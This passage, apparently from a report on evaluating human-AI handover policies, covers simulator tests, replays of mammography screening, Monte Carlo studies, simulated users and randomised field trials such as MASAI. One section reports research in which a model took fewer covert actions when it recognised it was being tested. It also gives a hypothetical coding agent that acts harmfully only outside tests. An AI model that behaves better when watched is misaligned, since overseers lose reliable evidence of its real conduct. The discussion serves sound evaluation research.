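A randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* shows how much it can matter whether the AI or the human gives an opinion first. As Cohen reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The AI gave its opinion first in one group and responded to the physician's opinion in the other. The software then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed, and the physician, who led every case, could discuss it further.

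Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using ordinary references. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant, but the AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, which wasn't significantly different from either group.

In the trial, the order also changed the AI's behaviour. The researchers had instructed the AI to reason independently, but in a sample of 58 cases it repeated all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second. When it went first, all three matched in 3% of cases. A physician who goes first may therefore think a second opinion has confirmed the diagnosis when the AI has only copied it. To check for this in a simulator, the platform can also run the AI on each case without the human's notes and compare the two answers.

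The result for time per case was less reliable. Physicians took 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was statistically significant only in a per-protocol analysis, where it grew to 92 seconds. Such an analysis keeps only the cases where everyone followed the assigned procedure, which can reintroduce confounding because those cases may have been simpler. In one in ten cases where the AI went second, the software failed to display the joint analysis. An organisation that would have the same fault in everyday use should include those cases when it analyses its results.

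The researchers called these results exploratory, and the results concern only how to use advice within human-led cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 review of similar studies, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with AI did not always beat the AI alone, as Khosravi and Huo's reanalysis also found.

### The right ranking with the wrong numbers

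Driving researchers use simulators to test how an automated car should hand control back to its driver. The car drives itself until it meets something it can't handle, such as a closed lane, and then alerts the driver to take over. Experimenters can randomise how much warning drivers get, whether the alert is a sound or a vibration in the seat, and whether drivers have been watching the road or a film. They measure how long drivers take to steer or brake, and how often they crash, in emergencies that would be unethical to stage on a public road.

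Driving-simulator researchers distinguish relative validity, where the options rank in the same order in the simulator as on real roads, from absolute validity, where the measurements also match. Suppose drivers in a simulator regain control 3 seconds after a sound and 4 seconds after a vibration, and both take 2 seconds longer on a real road. The simulator results correctly favour the sound, but a manufacturer that relied on the simulator times and gave drivers 4 seconds' warning would be giving them too little, because even with the sound they need 5.

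The fact-checking experiment shows the same distinction, although both of its stages took place in the simulator. Its predictions ranked the five policies correctly except for swapping two that were 0.2 points apart, a difference well within chance. The predictions would have been less useful to an organisation that wanted to know whether AI advice was worth its price, since the predicted benefit was nearly twice the measured one.

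The best threshold depends on how much more accurate humans are than the AI, and a simulator test can misestimate that difference. The AI will give much the same answers to the same cases in a simulator as at work, but people may not. In the earlier example, humans were 6 points better than the AI on the second group of 200 cases, and the extra cost of human time was worth 4 points. If unfamiliar screens made radiologists 3 points less accurate in the simulator, their measured advantage would be only 3 points, too small to justify that cost. The clinic would then leave those cases with the AI and get 12 more of them wrong than if radiologists had handled them. Comparing two displays for human-led cases is safer, because the unfamiliar screens would probably reduce accuracy about equally with both.

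An organisation can check absolute validity by including its current policy in the test and comparing the results with the policy's live results. Agarwal and colleagues made a similar comparison between their radiologists and the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and found no discernible difference in accuracy. This is good evidence that the participants were competent and made a normal effort. But the comparison covers only one condition, so it can't show whether AI advice would affect radiologists in the same way at work.

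To check the simulator's ranking of policies, the organisation needs live results for several of them. A simulator that ranked policies at random would put two in the right order half the time, but would get the full order of four differing policies right only once in 24 attempts on average.

### What randomisation cannot balance

Random assignment removes confounding inside the simulator, but it doesn't correct for conditions that affect every participant there and are absent from live work. Results that are right for the simulator may therefore not hold in live work.

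The obvious difference between a simulator and real work is the stakes. In the radiologist experiment, randomly selected participants could earn a $120 bonus, and their chance of getting it rose with their accuracy. The bonus didn't significantly change the effects of advice, which suggests that the radiologists weren't simply being careless because the patients were past cases. But a bonus is a weak substitute for the risk that a patient could die, and the experiment can't show how people behave when they are afraid of making a mistake.

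Simulator participants also have less practice than working moderators. When fact-checkers saw the AI's exact probability in their first block of statements, they spent 58 seconds on each one, compared with an average of 45 seconds under that policy across all positions in the order. Their accuracy hardly changed with practice. A moderator who has handled thousands of posts will be faster still, and may have stopped reading the advice.

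The fact-checkers also saw the right answer after every statement, so they could learn how far to trust the AI. Moderators rarely find out whether they were right. A simulator that gives feedback may therefore make the AI's advice look more useful than it would be in live moderation, so it should give feedback only if the live system does.

People take extra care when they know they are in a trial, and they may take even more if they suspect that the test contains traps. This extra care would favour a policy that relies on humans to catch the AI's mistakes. Online participants can also use their own chatbots, which blurs the comparison with unaided humans. In surveys from around the time of the fact-checking experiment, fewer than 10% of Prolific users said they often used AI on the platform, but researchers running a new test shouldn't assume that this is still true.

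More participants won't solve any of these problems, and can make an organisation more confident in the wrong answer. If a new policy gains 3 points in the simulator but would gain only 1 point at work, a test with 400 people might produce a 95% interval from 1 to 5 points, which just includes the true gain at work. With 1,600 people, the interval would run from 2 to 4 points and exclude it.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that studies comparing AI with physicians give limited insight into how useful AI is in practice. That criticism seems right if the studies are used to predict how many patients will benefit, but too harsh if they are used to reject a bad design before anyone uses it. Even a simulator that reproduces decisions accurately can fail to show how patients will fare. In a live trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, described in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support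 tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, an AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

A platform can reduce the gap by running part of the simulator test during moderators' normal work. It could tell moderators that their queues will sometimes contain stored posts with known answers, without telling them which ones, and randomise the advice shown with those posts. The moderators would then work at their usual speed, with their usual mix of cases, and a wrong decision on a stored post would still harm nobody.

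## Replaying stored cases and simulating the people

A simulator test with real moderators takes weeks to organise and can compare only a few policies. Three other methods need no live participants and can compare hundreds of thresholds in an afternoon. Replay applies a new policy to stored cases and calculates the results that policy would have produced. Monte Carlo simulation generates cases by drawing scores from an assumed distribution. In the newest method, a language model plays the user or the person overseeing the AI.

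### What a replay needs

Replay works best when the AI and a human have both judged every stored case. For each threshold, the analyst takes the AI's decision on cases at or above it and the human's decision on cases below it, then counts how many were right. This removes confounding from the comparison of decisions, because both parties judged the same cases, whoever led at the time.

Logs from a working handover policy usually contain only the leader's decision, so a replay inherits their confounding. In the 1,000-case example, an analyst replaying a higher threshold might assume that humans would get 85% of the next 200 cases right, as they did with the hard ones. The AI gets 91% of these 200 right, so the analyst would predict 12 more errors. Humans would actually get 97% right, so the change would prevent 12 errors. The analyst can avoid such guesses in only two situations. If the leader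 was chosen at random, the analyst can use inverse-probability weights. If the missing decisions are the AI's, the analyst may still be able to run the AI on the old cases.

### Replacing a radiologist with AI

Breast screening suits replay because many countries have two radiologists read every scan, and an AI can read the stored images years later. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, replayed 275,900 screenings from 2009 to 2019 at seven British and Hungarian sites. At these sites, the first radiologist read each scan alone, and the second could look at the first's opinion. If they disagreed, the scan went to arbitration.

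The replay kept the first radiologist's decision and replaced the second radiologist with an AI. If the AI agreed with the first radiologist, that decision stood. If they disagreed, the researchers used the original arbitration decision. If there had been no arbitration, they used the second radiologist's opinion, which in those cases matched the first's.

At the British sites, the share of cancers detected fell from 86.1% to 83.9%, and the share of women recalled for more tests stayed at 3.8%. In Hungary, detection fell from 88.8% to 87.5% and recalls from 9.2% to 7.8%. All of these results were within the study's margin for being no worse than two radiologists, a relative loss of up to 10%.

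The AI disagreed with the first radiologist much more often than the second radiologist had, so arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases. If an arbitration takes k times as long as an ordinary read, the human workload falls by

1 − (1 + 0.123k)/(2 + 0.033k).

The saving is 44.8% if k is 1 and 30.0% if k is 4, the range Sharma and colleagues report. If k is above about 11, the AI adds work. The MASAI trial in Sweden measured a saving of about 44% in live screening, though the AI had a different role.

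Norwegian figures suggest that k can be large. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, report an average of 41 seconds for an ordinary read and 2 minutes 12 seconds for a consensus discussion, which involves two or three radiologists. With an average of 2.5 radiologists per discussion, k is about 8 and the saving would be only 12%. Hovda and colleagues deliberately rounded the times up for their own estimates, to one minute for a read and five minutes for a discussion. With those times, k is 12.5 and the workload would rise by about 5%. Arbitration by a single radiologist would take less radiologist time.

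Recalls matter even more, because each takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. Hovda and colleagues calculate that replacing one of the two readers throughout Norway would save about as much work as 3.3 radiologists do in a year. By their figures, a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9% would cancel that saving.

### Would the readers have decided the same?

The replay assumes that readers would have made the same decisions with AI present. Sharma and colleagues state this assumption for the arbitrators, whose stored decisions followed disagreements between two people rather than between a person and an AI. The first radiologist might also read differently knowing that the second reader is software.

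There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. Arbitrators would get nearly four times as many cases, and they might start dismissing the AI's flags if most were false alarms. They might also trust the AI too much. Recalling just 5% of the roughly 25,000 extra cases would mean further tests for about 1,250 more women. AI information did sway the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' rereading study.

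The rule for missing arbitrations also hides some of what the AI might contribute. The original screening had missed 373 cancers that were diagnosed before the next screening was due. The AI flagged 111 of them, but the replay counted only 27 as detected. If neither radiologist had flagged the scan, the replay always discarded the AI's flag, so it can't show how often the AI would catch a cancer that both had missed.

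Sharma and colleagues therefore expect their figures to be a lower bound on the cancers that radiologists and AI would find together. This is plausible but not certain, because the AI also missed 273 of the 2,310 cancers that the original screening had found. When both radiologists had flagged one of these cancers without arbitration, the replay kept the recall, but a live arbitrator might have agreed with the AI and not recalled the patient.

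### Thresholds in the Danish replay

In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) replayed 249,402 screenings from southern Denmark, including 2,033 cancers. They tried three roles for an AI that scores each scan from 0 to 100.

| AI's role | AI's thresholds | Change in human reads | Change in arbitration rate | Change in cancers found |
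|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the first radiologist | Flags scans above 81 | −48.8% | +0.99 points | About 15 more (could be chance) |
| Replaces the second radiologist | Flags scans above 81 | −48.7% | +1.22 points | About 30 fewer |
| Leads low-risk and high-risk scans; two radiologists read the rest | Clears scans below 3.4 and recalls those above 95.3 | −49.7% | −0.88 points | About 27 more |

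At the threshold of 81, the AI working alone was as good as the average first radiologist at clearing healthy women. It was a reasonable replacement for the first radiologist but a worse one for the second, because the second radiologists were generally more experienced. A threshold that suits one team may therefore be wrong for another.

In the last arrangement, raising the lower threshold saves more reading but clears more scans without a radiologist looking at them. Lowering the upper threshold sends more women for tests on the AI's decision alone. Many pairs of thresholds would halve the reading, so the researchers picked the pair that also kept the recall rate unchanged.

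Elhakim and colleagues tested each role at only one setting, so their results don't show how much a slightly higher or lower setting would change the outcome. The change can be large, as it was for arbitration in the two-threshold study mentioned earlier.

The Danish study handled missing arbitrations differently from Sharma and colleagues, by simulating decisions as accurate as those of the original arbitrators. This allows the AI to find cancers that both radiologists missed. However, in the original disagreements, at least one radiologist had noticed something suspicious. Arbitrators may be less accurate on scans that only the AI has flagged, in which case the Danish figures are too favourable.

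Elhakim and colleagues also used the same screenings to choose the thresholds and to test them, which they admit may overstate the AI's accuracy. The bias is probably small with so many scans and so few thresholds. It would be larger for a platform that tried 100 thresholds on 1,000 posts, because the best threshold's score would be partly due to luck. The platform should choose the threshold on some of the posts and test it on the others.

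### How much could humans add?

A replay can also show the most that any handover policy could gain from a particular group of people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5-mini and from at least three people on each of 1,586 questions covering knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and spotting deception. They chose confidence thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

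The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and handing its less confident questions to people raised this only to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even a policy that always chose correctly between them would have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, because it was often just as confident when it was wrong, so improving the confidence score would help this system more than adjusting the threshold.

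This ceiling applies only to people working without AI advice. On a set of questions where the AI was least confident, people got 28.4% right unaided. In a new experiment, Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, and those people got 38.3% right. The stored unaided answers could not have predicted this. If a policy changes what people see, the organisation has to collect new decisions.

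A policy can also divide up a single case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, applied this idea to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An AI scored ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and clarity, and humans supplied judgments on only a few. Under their simplest model, the value of asking a human about aspect j is proportional to

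βⱼ² × Var(Rⱼ).

Rⱼ is the part of the human judgment that the AI's scores can't predict, and βⱼ is how strongly that part is related to the paper's overall score. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high, subtracting two points fixes the problem and a human isn't needed. If it gives every paper the same score for originality, a human should judge originality, provided it matters to the overall score.

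The average error in predicting the overall score was 0.475 points with human judgments on three of the ten aspects, and 0.481 with human judgments on all ten and no AI. The formula picked evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed instruction to ask about those three would have worked just as well.

The human judgments weren't fully independent of the overall scores they were used to predict, because a language model had extracted them from old reviews by the same people who gave the scores. When Tan and colleagues took the judgments from one reviewer and the scores from the others, judgments on three aspects still provided 89% to 95% of the possible improvement over AI alone. But these reviewers had all written full reviews, and a reviewer who is asked about only three aspects might read less carefully.

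The formula never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues suggest that humans always judge such aspects. A moderation platform has the same problem with credible threats, which are too rare to affect average accuracy much.

### Monte Carlo simulation from assumed scores

An organisation with no stored human decisions can still explore thresholds by inventing cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) does this for a policy with two thresholds. Both apply to a score, which is the AI's probability that a case is positive, for example that a payment is fraudulent. The AI rejects cases below the lower threshold and accepts those above the upper one, and humans lead the cases in between.

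The simulation draws 10,000 scores from an assumed distribution, applies a pair of thresholds and counts the errors. Muric and Minton repeat this 100 times for each of 900 pairs. They assume that human reviewers are always right and that the AI's probabilities are accurate, so 90% of cases scored 0.9 are positive.

They measure performance with F1, which is

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of positives correctly identified, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed positives. F1 ignores correct rejections, so when positives are rare, a system can't get a high score just by rejecting everything.

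In one assumed distribution, half the scores cluster near 0 and half near 1. If humans can review 20% of 10,000 cases, the best thresholds give an F1 of about 0.93. The AI then makes roughly 700 errors on the 8,000 cases it leads, split evenly between false alarms and missed positives. With 5,000 positives in total, F1 is 9,300/(9,300 + 700).

Without any review, there would be about 1,175 errors and F1 would be 0.88. The first 1,000 reviews prevent about 280 errors and the next 1,000 about 195, because the most uncertain cases go to humans first.

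The assumption of perfect reviewers makes a large difference. The table relaxes it for the 20% budget, again with errors split evenly.

| Reviewers' error rate | Errors per 10,000 cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 900 | 0.91 |
| 24% | 1,180 | 0.88 |

If reviewers get 24% of these cases wrong, they don't improve accuracy, because the AI would have done equally well. This is a realistic concern, since cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. In Xu and colleagues' study, unaided people did worse than the AI on the low-confidence questions.

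Muric and Minton also applied the method to scores from their own record-matching system. They calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of the pairs going to review. However, they had no correct answers to check the matches against. The calculation therefore relies on the AI's probabilities being accurate, and an overconfident AI would also appear to do very well.

A Monte Carlo study has no confounding because its cases are simulated. It helps identify which assumptions matter and estimate how many reviewers a policy might need, but the organisation still has to measure how accurate its own reviewers and its AI's probabilities are.

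### Language models as users

Some handover decisions come up during a conversation, as when a customer-service AI decides whether to pass a customer to a person. Replay is difficult here because the customer's next message depends on what the AI has just written, so developers often have a second language model play the customer.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people. Both groups used the same AI agent for the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

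Most simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones because they cooperated more and gave more of the necessary details at the start. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Neither more capable models nor models specially trained to imitate users were reliably more realistic.

A company that relied on the most favourable simulator would expect the AI to fail in 222 of every 1,000 conversations and might staff its human team accordingly. With people like those in the study, it would fail in 364. (Those participants were also playing a role, so real customers might differ again.)

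The size and direction of the error can vary with the task. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar shopping tasks. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of them.

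Part of this pattern may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs each. A task that the agent completes 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing in all five. Among real users, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that chance in the sorting doesn't explain. A threshold tuned on simulated customers could leave speakers of African American Vernacular English with an AI that often fails them.

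### Can simulated people rank two policies?

A simulator can get the numbers wrong and still rank policies correctly, but only if its simulated people respond to a change in the AI as real people do. Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, using real chatbot conversations in which the AI had either challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's. Huang compared each user's actual reply with the reply a simulator wrote at the same point.

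Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, so it pushed back too often and showed no effect of challenging the user. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 came closer to the real effect but pushed back far too often overall. A test of one simulator is therefore weak evidence about how another will perform.

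The Luna simulator responded mainly to whether the AI was right. When the AI wrongly challenged a user, the simulator pushed back 49% of the time, compared with 24% for real users. When the AI wrongly endorsed a user's belief, the simulator pushed back 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. If simulated overseers behave similarly, they will catch many mistakes that real ones would miss, and a policy that relies on human checking will look safer than it is. Huang used language models to label the replies and judge who was right, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large.

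Simulated people can also bring confounding back into a randomised comparison. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a language model told to play a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may start playing a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. The two arms then contain different people even though they began with the same description.

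In a real experiment, the average result for people with description L under policy A = a is

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | L).

Y is the outcome and X is everything about the person that the description leaves out. Random assignment makes the mix of people, P(X = x | L), the same in both arms. In the simulation, the mix becomes P(X = x | A = a, L), which depends on the policy, and simulating more people won't correct this.

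Lin and colleagues propose asking each simulated person about something that the policy can't affect. If 55% of simulated moderators claim more than five years' experience under one policy and 40% under the other, the two groups differ in more than the policy, which can bias the comparison. The researchers found such differences in several major families of models. Adding the relevant fact to the description of the person reduced the bias, but adding less relevant details sometimes made it worse.

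Some evidence supports using simulated people. *PRISM-X* (2026) used GPT-4o and each human participant's profile to create a simulated twin, and Huang reports similar effects in people and their twins. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems widely with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the systems' ranking holds. For a handover policy, that set should include cases on both sides of every threshold under consideration.

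### When the AI recognises the test

The AI, as well as the people, may behave differently in a test. This is a concern for agents that can work out from the details of a task that it probably isn't real, but not for a mammogram classifier, which gives the same scan the same score every time.

Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately hiding relevant information from its user. In tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and their experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The model may therefore have improved less in ordinary use than the test results suggest.

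A coding agent might take a seriously harmful action in 1% of ordinary sessions but never in a test it recognises. If it recognised 80% of tests, the simulator would show a rate of 0.2%. This error favours policies that let the AI lead more often, because the simulated results leave out some of the harm that human checks would prevent. Random assignment doesn't correct the error, since the agent can recognise the test under any policy. Simulated users may make recognition easier, because they are unusually polite and give a lot of information at once.

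Developers can check the agent's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but an agent might recognise one without writing that down. Replaying actions that the agent proposed during real work is safer, because there was no test to recognise. Developers can also compare the simulator's results with live results for the current policy. If the simulator shows a much lower rate of harmful actions than live use does, its results for a policy that gives the AI more freedom are probably too optimistic as well.

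## Running a field pilot with random assignment

Unlike a replay or a simulator test, a randomised field pilot includes the effects of people relying on the AI. For example, radiologists may read less closely, queues may build up elsewhere, and patients may start treatment earlier or later. But a pilot takes months or years and puts real people at risk, so the organisation should settle the details beforehand.

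### Silent running first

For the first few weeks, the AI should score every live case and record what it would have decided, while staff handle the cases as usual without seeing its output.

Silent running shows whether the software works on the site's own cases. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, two radiologists read the scans that the AI gave its highest score, 10, and one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9. The AI was set to give each score to about a tenth of scans, so the average scan would need 1.1 reads instead of 2, a saving of 45%. If silent running at a clinic with different X-ray machines showed that 30% of scans scored 10, the clinic could expect a saving of only 35%.

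The silent run also provides a limited safety check. If radiologists find no cancer among 3,000 scans that the AI would have cleared, the AI's miss rate on such scans is probably below 1 in 1,000, because the upper 95% limit on the rate of an event that hasn't occurred in n cases is roughly 3/n. However, this check wouldn't detect cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and it can't show how staff would respond to the AI's output, since they haven't seen it. At the end of the silent run, the clinic fixes the AI's version and threshold for the whole trial.

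### Assignment, consent and stopping rules

Researchers can then randomly assign individual people, clinic days or whole sites, depending on how much one case affects the next. The people who book or select cases shouldn't know the next assignment. A receptionist who knows that Tuesday will be an AI day may book nervous patients for Wednesday instead. In MASAI, software randomised each scan after the radiographer had taken it, and neither the radiographer nor the woman knew which group it was in.

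MASAI's organisers told women about the trial in their screening invitations and let them opt out. Only 172 of 106,106 did, so the trial covered nearly everyone who came. Asking for explicit consent usually leaves out more people, and those who agree may differ from those who don't. But an opt-out is easier to defend when a human reads every scan, as in MASAI, than when an AI clears some alone. Either way, people should choose before random assignment, because otherwise those who dislike AI would drop out of only one group.

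A stopping rule specifies in advance what would end the trial early. Without one, five checks at the usual 5% significance level give about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, so trial designers normally require much stronger evidence at early checks. An organisation may reasonably accept more false alarms when it is looking for harm.

MASAI had a safety check after 80,000 women. To pass, AI-supported screening had to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 under standard screening, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. This was a weak safeguard, because AI-supported screening could have found 40% fewer cancers than standard screening and still passed. The check also came late, as the researchers first matched the women to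 the cancer registry in September 2022, three months before recruitment ended.

In the Kenyan trial of an AI tool for clinicians, by contrast, a safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. The researchers set no formal rule for stopping early if the AI proved beneficial (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

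Early checks can use only outcomes that appear quickly, such as recalls and overrides. The final analysis has to wait until missed cases are found. On a moderation platform, that might take a few weeks of complaints and appeals. In breast screening, researchers wait for interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear scan and the next scheduled one, or within two years of the clear scan if it was the woman's last scheduled one.

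### How many more missed cases are acceptable?

A policy that saves work may be worth adopting even if it is no more accurate, provided it isn't much worse. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is much worse. The organisation chooses a margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy it would accept, and the policy passes if the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excludes any larger loss. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial will often find none even if the new policy is much worse.

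MASAI randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main outcome was the interval cancer rate, with a margin of 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' rates had to be below 1.20. The screening results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

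| Outcome | AI-supported screening (53,043 women) | Two radiologists without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening took 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The policy passed narrowly. By the method the trial used for its other ratios, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20. The result makes a rise of more than 18% unlikely, but it doesn't establish that interval cancers fell.

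MASAI was also lucky to meet its margin. If the two policies had been equally good, with 93 interval cancers expected in each group, it would have had only about a one-in-four chance of doing so. An 80% chance would have required around 540,000 women. At the observed rates, 100,000 women were enough only if AI reduced interval cancers by more than a fifth.

Lång and colleagues considered reading workload alongside interval cancers when they set the margin. A 20% rise would have meant about 19 more interval cancers in the AI group and roughly 49,000 fewer readings. At the Norwegian average of 41 seconds per reading, this works out to one more interval cancer for about every 30 hours of radiologists' time saved. Many patients would probably consider that margin too generous, and an organisation should do this calculation before it agrees to a percentage.

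AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than screening without AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have appeared at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. Following the women through another round would help to distinguish these cases, because the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round if AI had found them earlier. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity, the share of known cancers found at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. But finding more cancers raises sensitivity even if none of them would have become interval cancers. Even with as many interval cancers as the other group (93 instead of 82), the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

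### MASAI tested a package

A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so all its cases were human-led, and the AI never cleared a scan alone. In the AI group, the software determined the number of readers, showed them its risk score, and for scores of 8 to 10 could also mark suspicious areas on the image. Readers had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% for risk, except for obvious false alarms. Any of these features could have helped to find the extra cancers, and the trial can't separate their effects.

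The trial also can't show whether 9 was the right maximum score for using a single reader. Giving scans that scored 9 a second reader might have caught more cancers, while giving some scans that scored 10 only one reader might have saved more work without missing more cancers. To find out, the trial would have had to assign one or two readers at random within a band of scores.

The researchers never ran the AI on the control group's scans. Doing so without showing radiologists the scores would have helped a little, because the researchers could have compared women with the same score in the two groups to see where the package did better than two unaided radiologists. If the clinic still has the images, it could score them now, although 93 interval cancers spread over ten scores would allow only a rough comparison.

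A software update may also change what a threshold means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, the one used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and version 2.1 to 93.5%, so the same threshold would send more of these cancers to two readers. For interval cancers, the share scoring 10 stayed at about 45%.

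### Clinic days in the EDITH trial

EDITH, a trial in England, plans to compare two roles for AI with current practice. Its entry in a public trials registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Chance will assign each clinic day at a centre to one of three arms:

- Two human experts read each scan, as they do now.
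- One expert reads the scan, and AI replaces the second reader.
- AI sorts the scans first, so that one expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read the rest.

In both AI arms, disagreements and any scans with a very high AI score go to human arbitration. When the entry was last edited, in November 2025, EDITH was not yet recruiting. The first women were due to enrol on 1 May 2026 and the last in November 2028.

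The researchers will consider an AI arm's gain clinically meaningful only if the arm finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than current practice. Each AI arm may recall at most two more women per 1,000, or about 440 in an arm of 220,000. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so it can't show how many cancers each arm missed. A later analysis will cover interval cancers and the cancers found at the next screening round, which MASAI's two-year follow-up did not include.

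Assigning whole days reduces the mixing of policies. Staff can handle all of a day's scans the same way instead of switching between scans with and without AI, and they are less likely to see AI output for a woman in the control arm. If a centre reads each day's scans as a single batch, the arm also determines the workload and mix of cases for that batch. Assigning by day offers less protection against mixing if staff read scans from several days together or if the same arbitrators handle all three arms at once. Readers can also carry habits from one day to the next.

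Because every centre will run all three arms, an unusually good centre can't skew the comparison between them. Each centre will use a single AI tool, chosen at random. This means staff don't have to learn several systems, but it makes the tools hard to compare. With five tools, each would have only about six centres. The researchers therefore plan to run the competing tools on the same stored mammograms towards the end of the trial.

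### Randomising the parts separately

Another way to separate the effects of a package's parts is to randomise each part independently. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, did this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare penalties against companies. Humans led every case, and the experiment tested whether managers or an algorithm should choose the analyst. A moderation platform faces a similar question when its AI hands over a post and someone has to choose a moderator.

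The algorithm made a list of cases for every analyst. In the final sample of 1,405 cases, 56 analysts worked from its lists. For the other 39, the agency erased the algorithm's assignments and let managers distribute the cases, so both groups' cases came from the same pool. A separate draw determined which cases displayed a suggested completion date.

By the end of 2023, analysts had finished 44% of the cases in the managers' group and 38% of those in the algorithm's group. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced on-time completion by 5 percentage points and that suggested dates raised it by about 4. The evidence for both effects is weak. The 95% interval for the algorithm runs from roughly no effect to a 10-point reduction, and a test based on reshuffling the assignments gave a p-value of 0.07.

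Managers may have done better because they knew their staff. In the managers' group, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case, compared with 3 points in the algorithm's group. The algorithm had no data on who wrote well or worked reliably under pressure.

The experiment may also have exaggerated the managers' advantage. They had fewer analysts than usual to assign cases to, so they could think harder about each assignment. After the draw, the agency dropped 7 of the 46 lists in the managers' group but only 2 of the 58 in the algorithm's, which could have made the groups less alike.

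The result for suggested dates shows how interference can arise even within one person's workload. Analysts might have worked on the dated cases first and delayed the others. If so, putting dates on every case would have an effect of much less than 4 points.

### Rare outcomes in the Kenyan trial

The Kenyan trial tested AI Consult, an assistant built on GPT-4o that checked clinicians' notes as they wrote them and warned of possible mistakes. Researchers randomly assigned 52 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with the assistant and 51 to work without it. The clinicians stayed in charge of every case and could ignore the advice. Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group.

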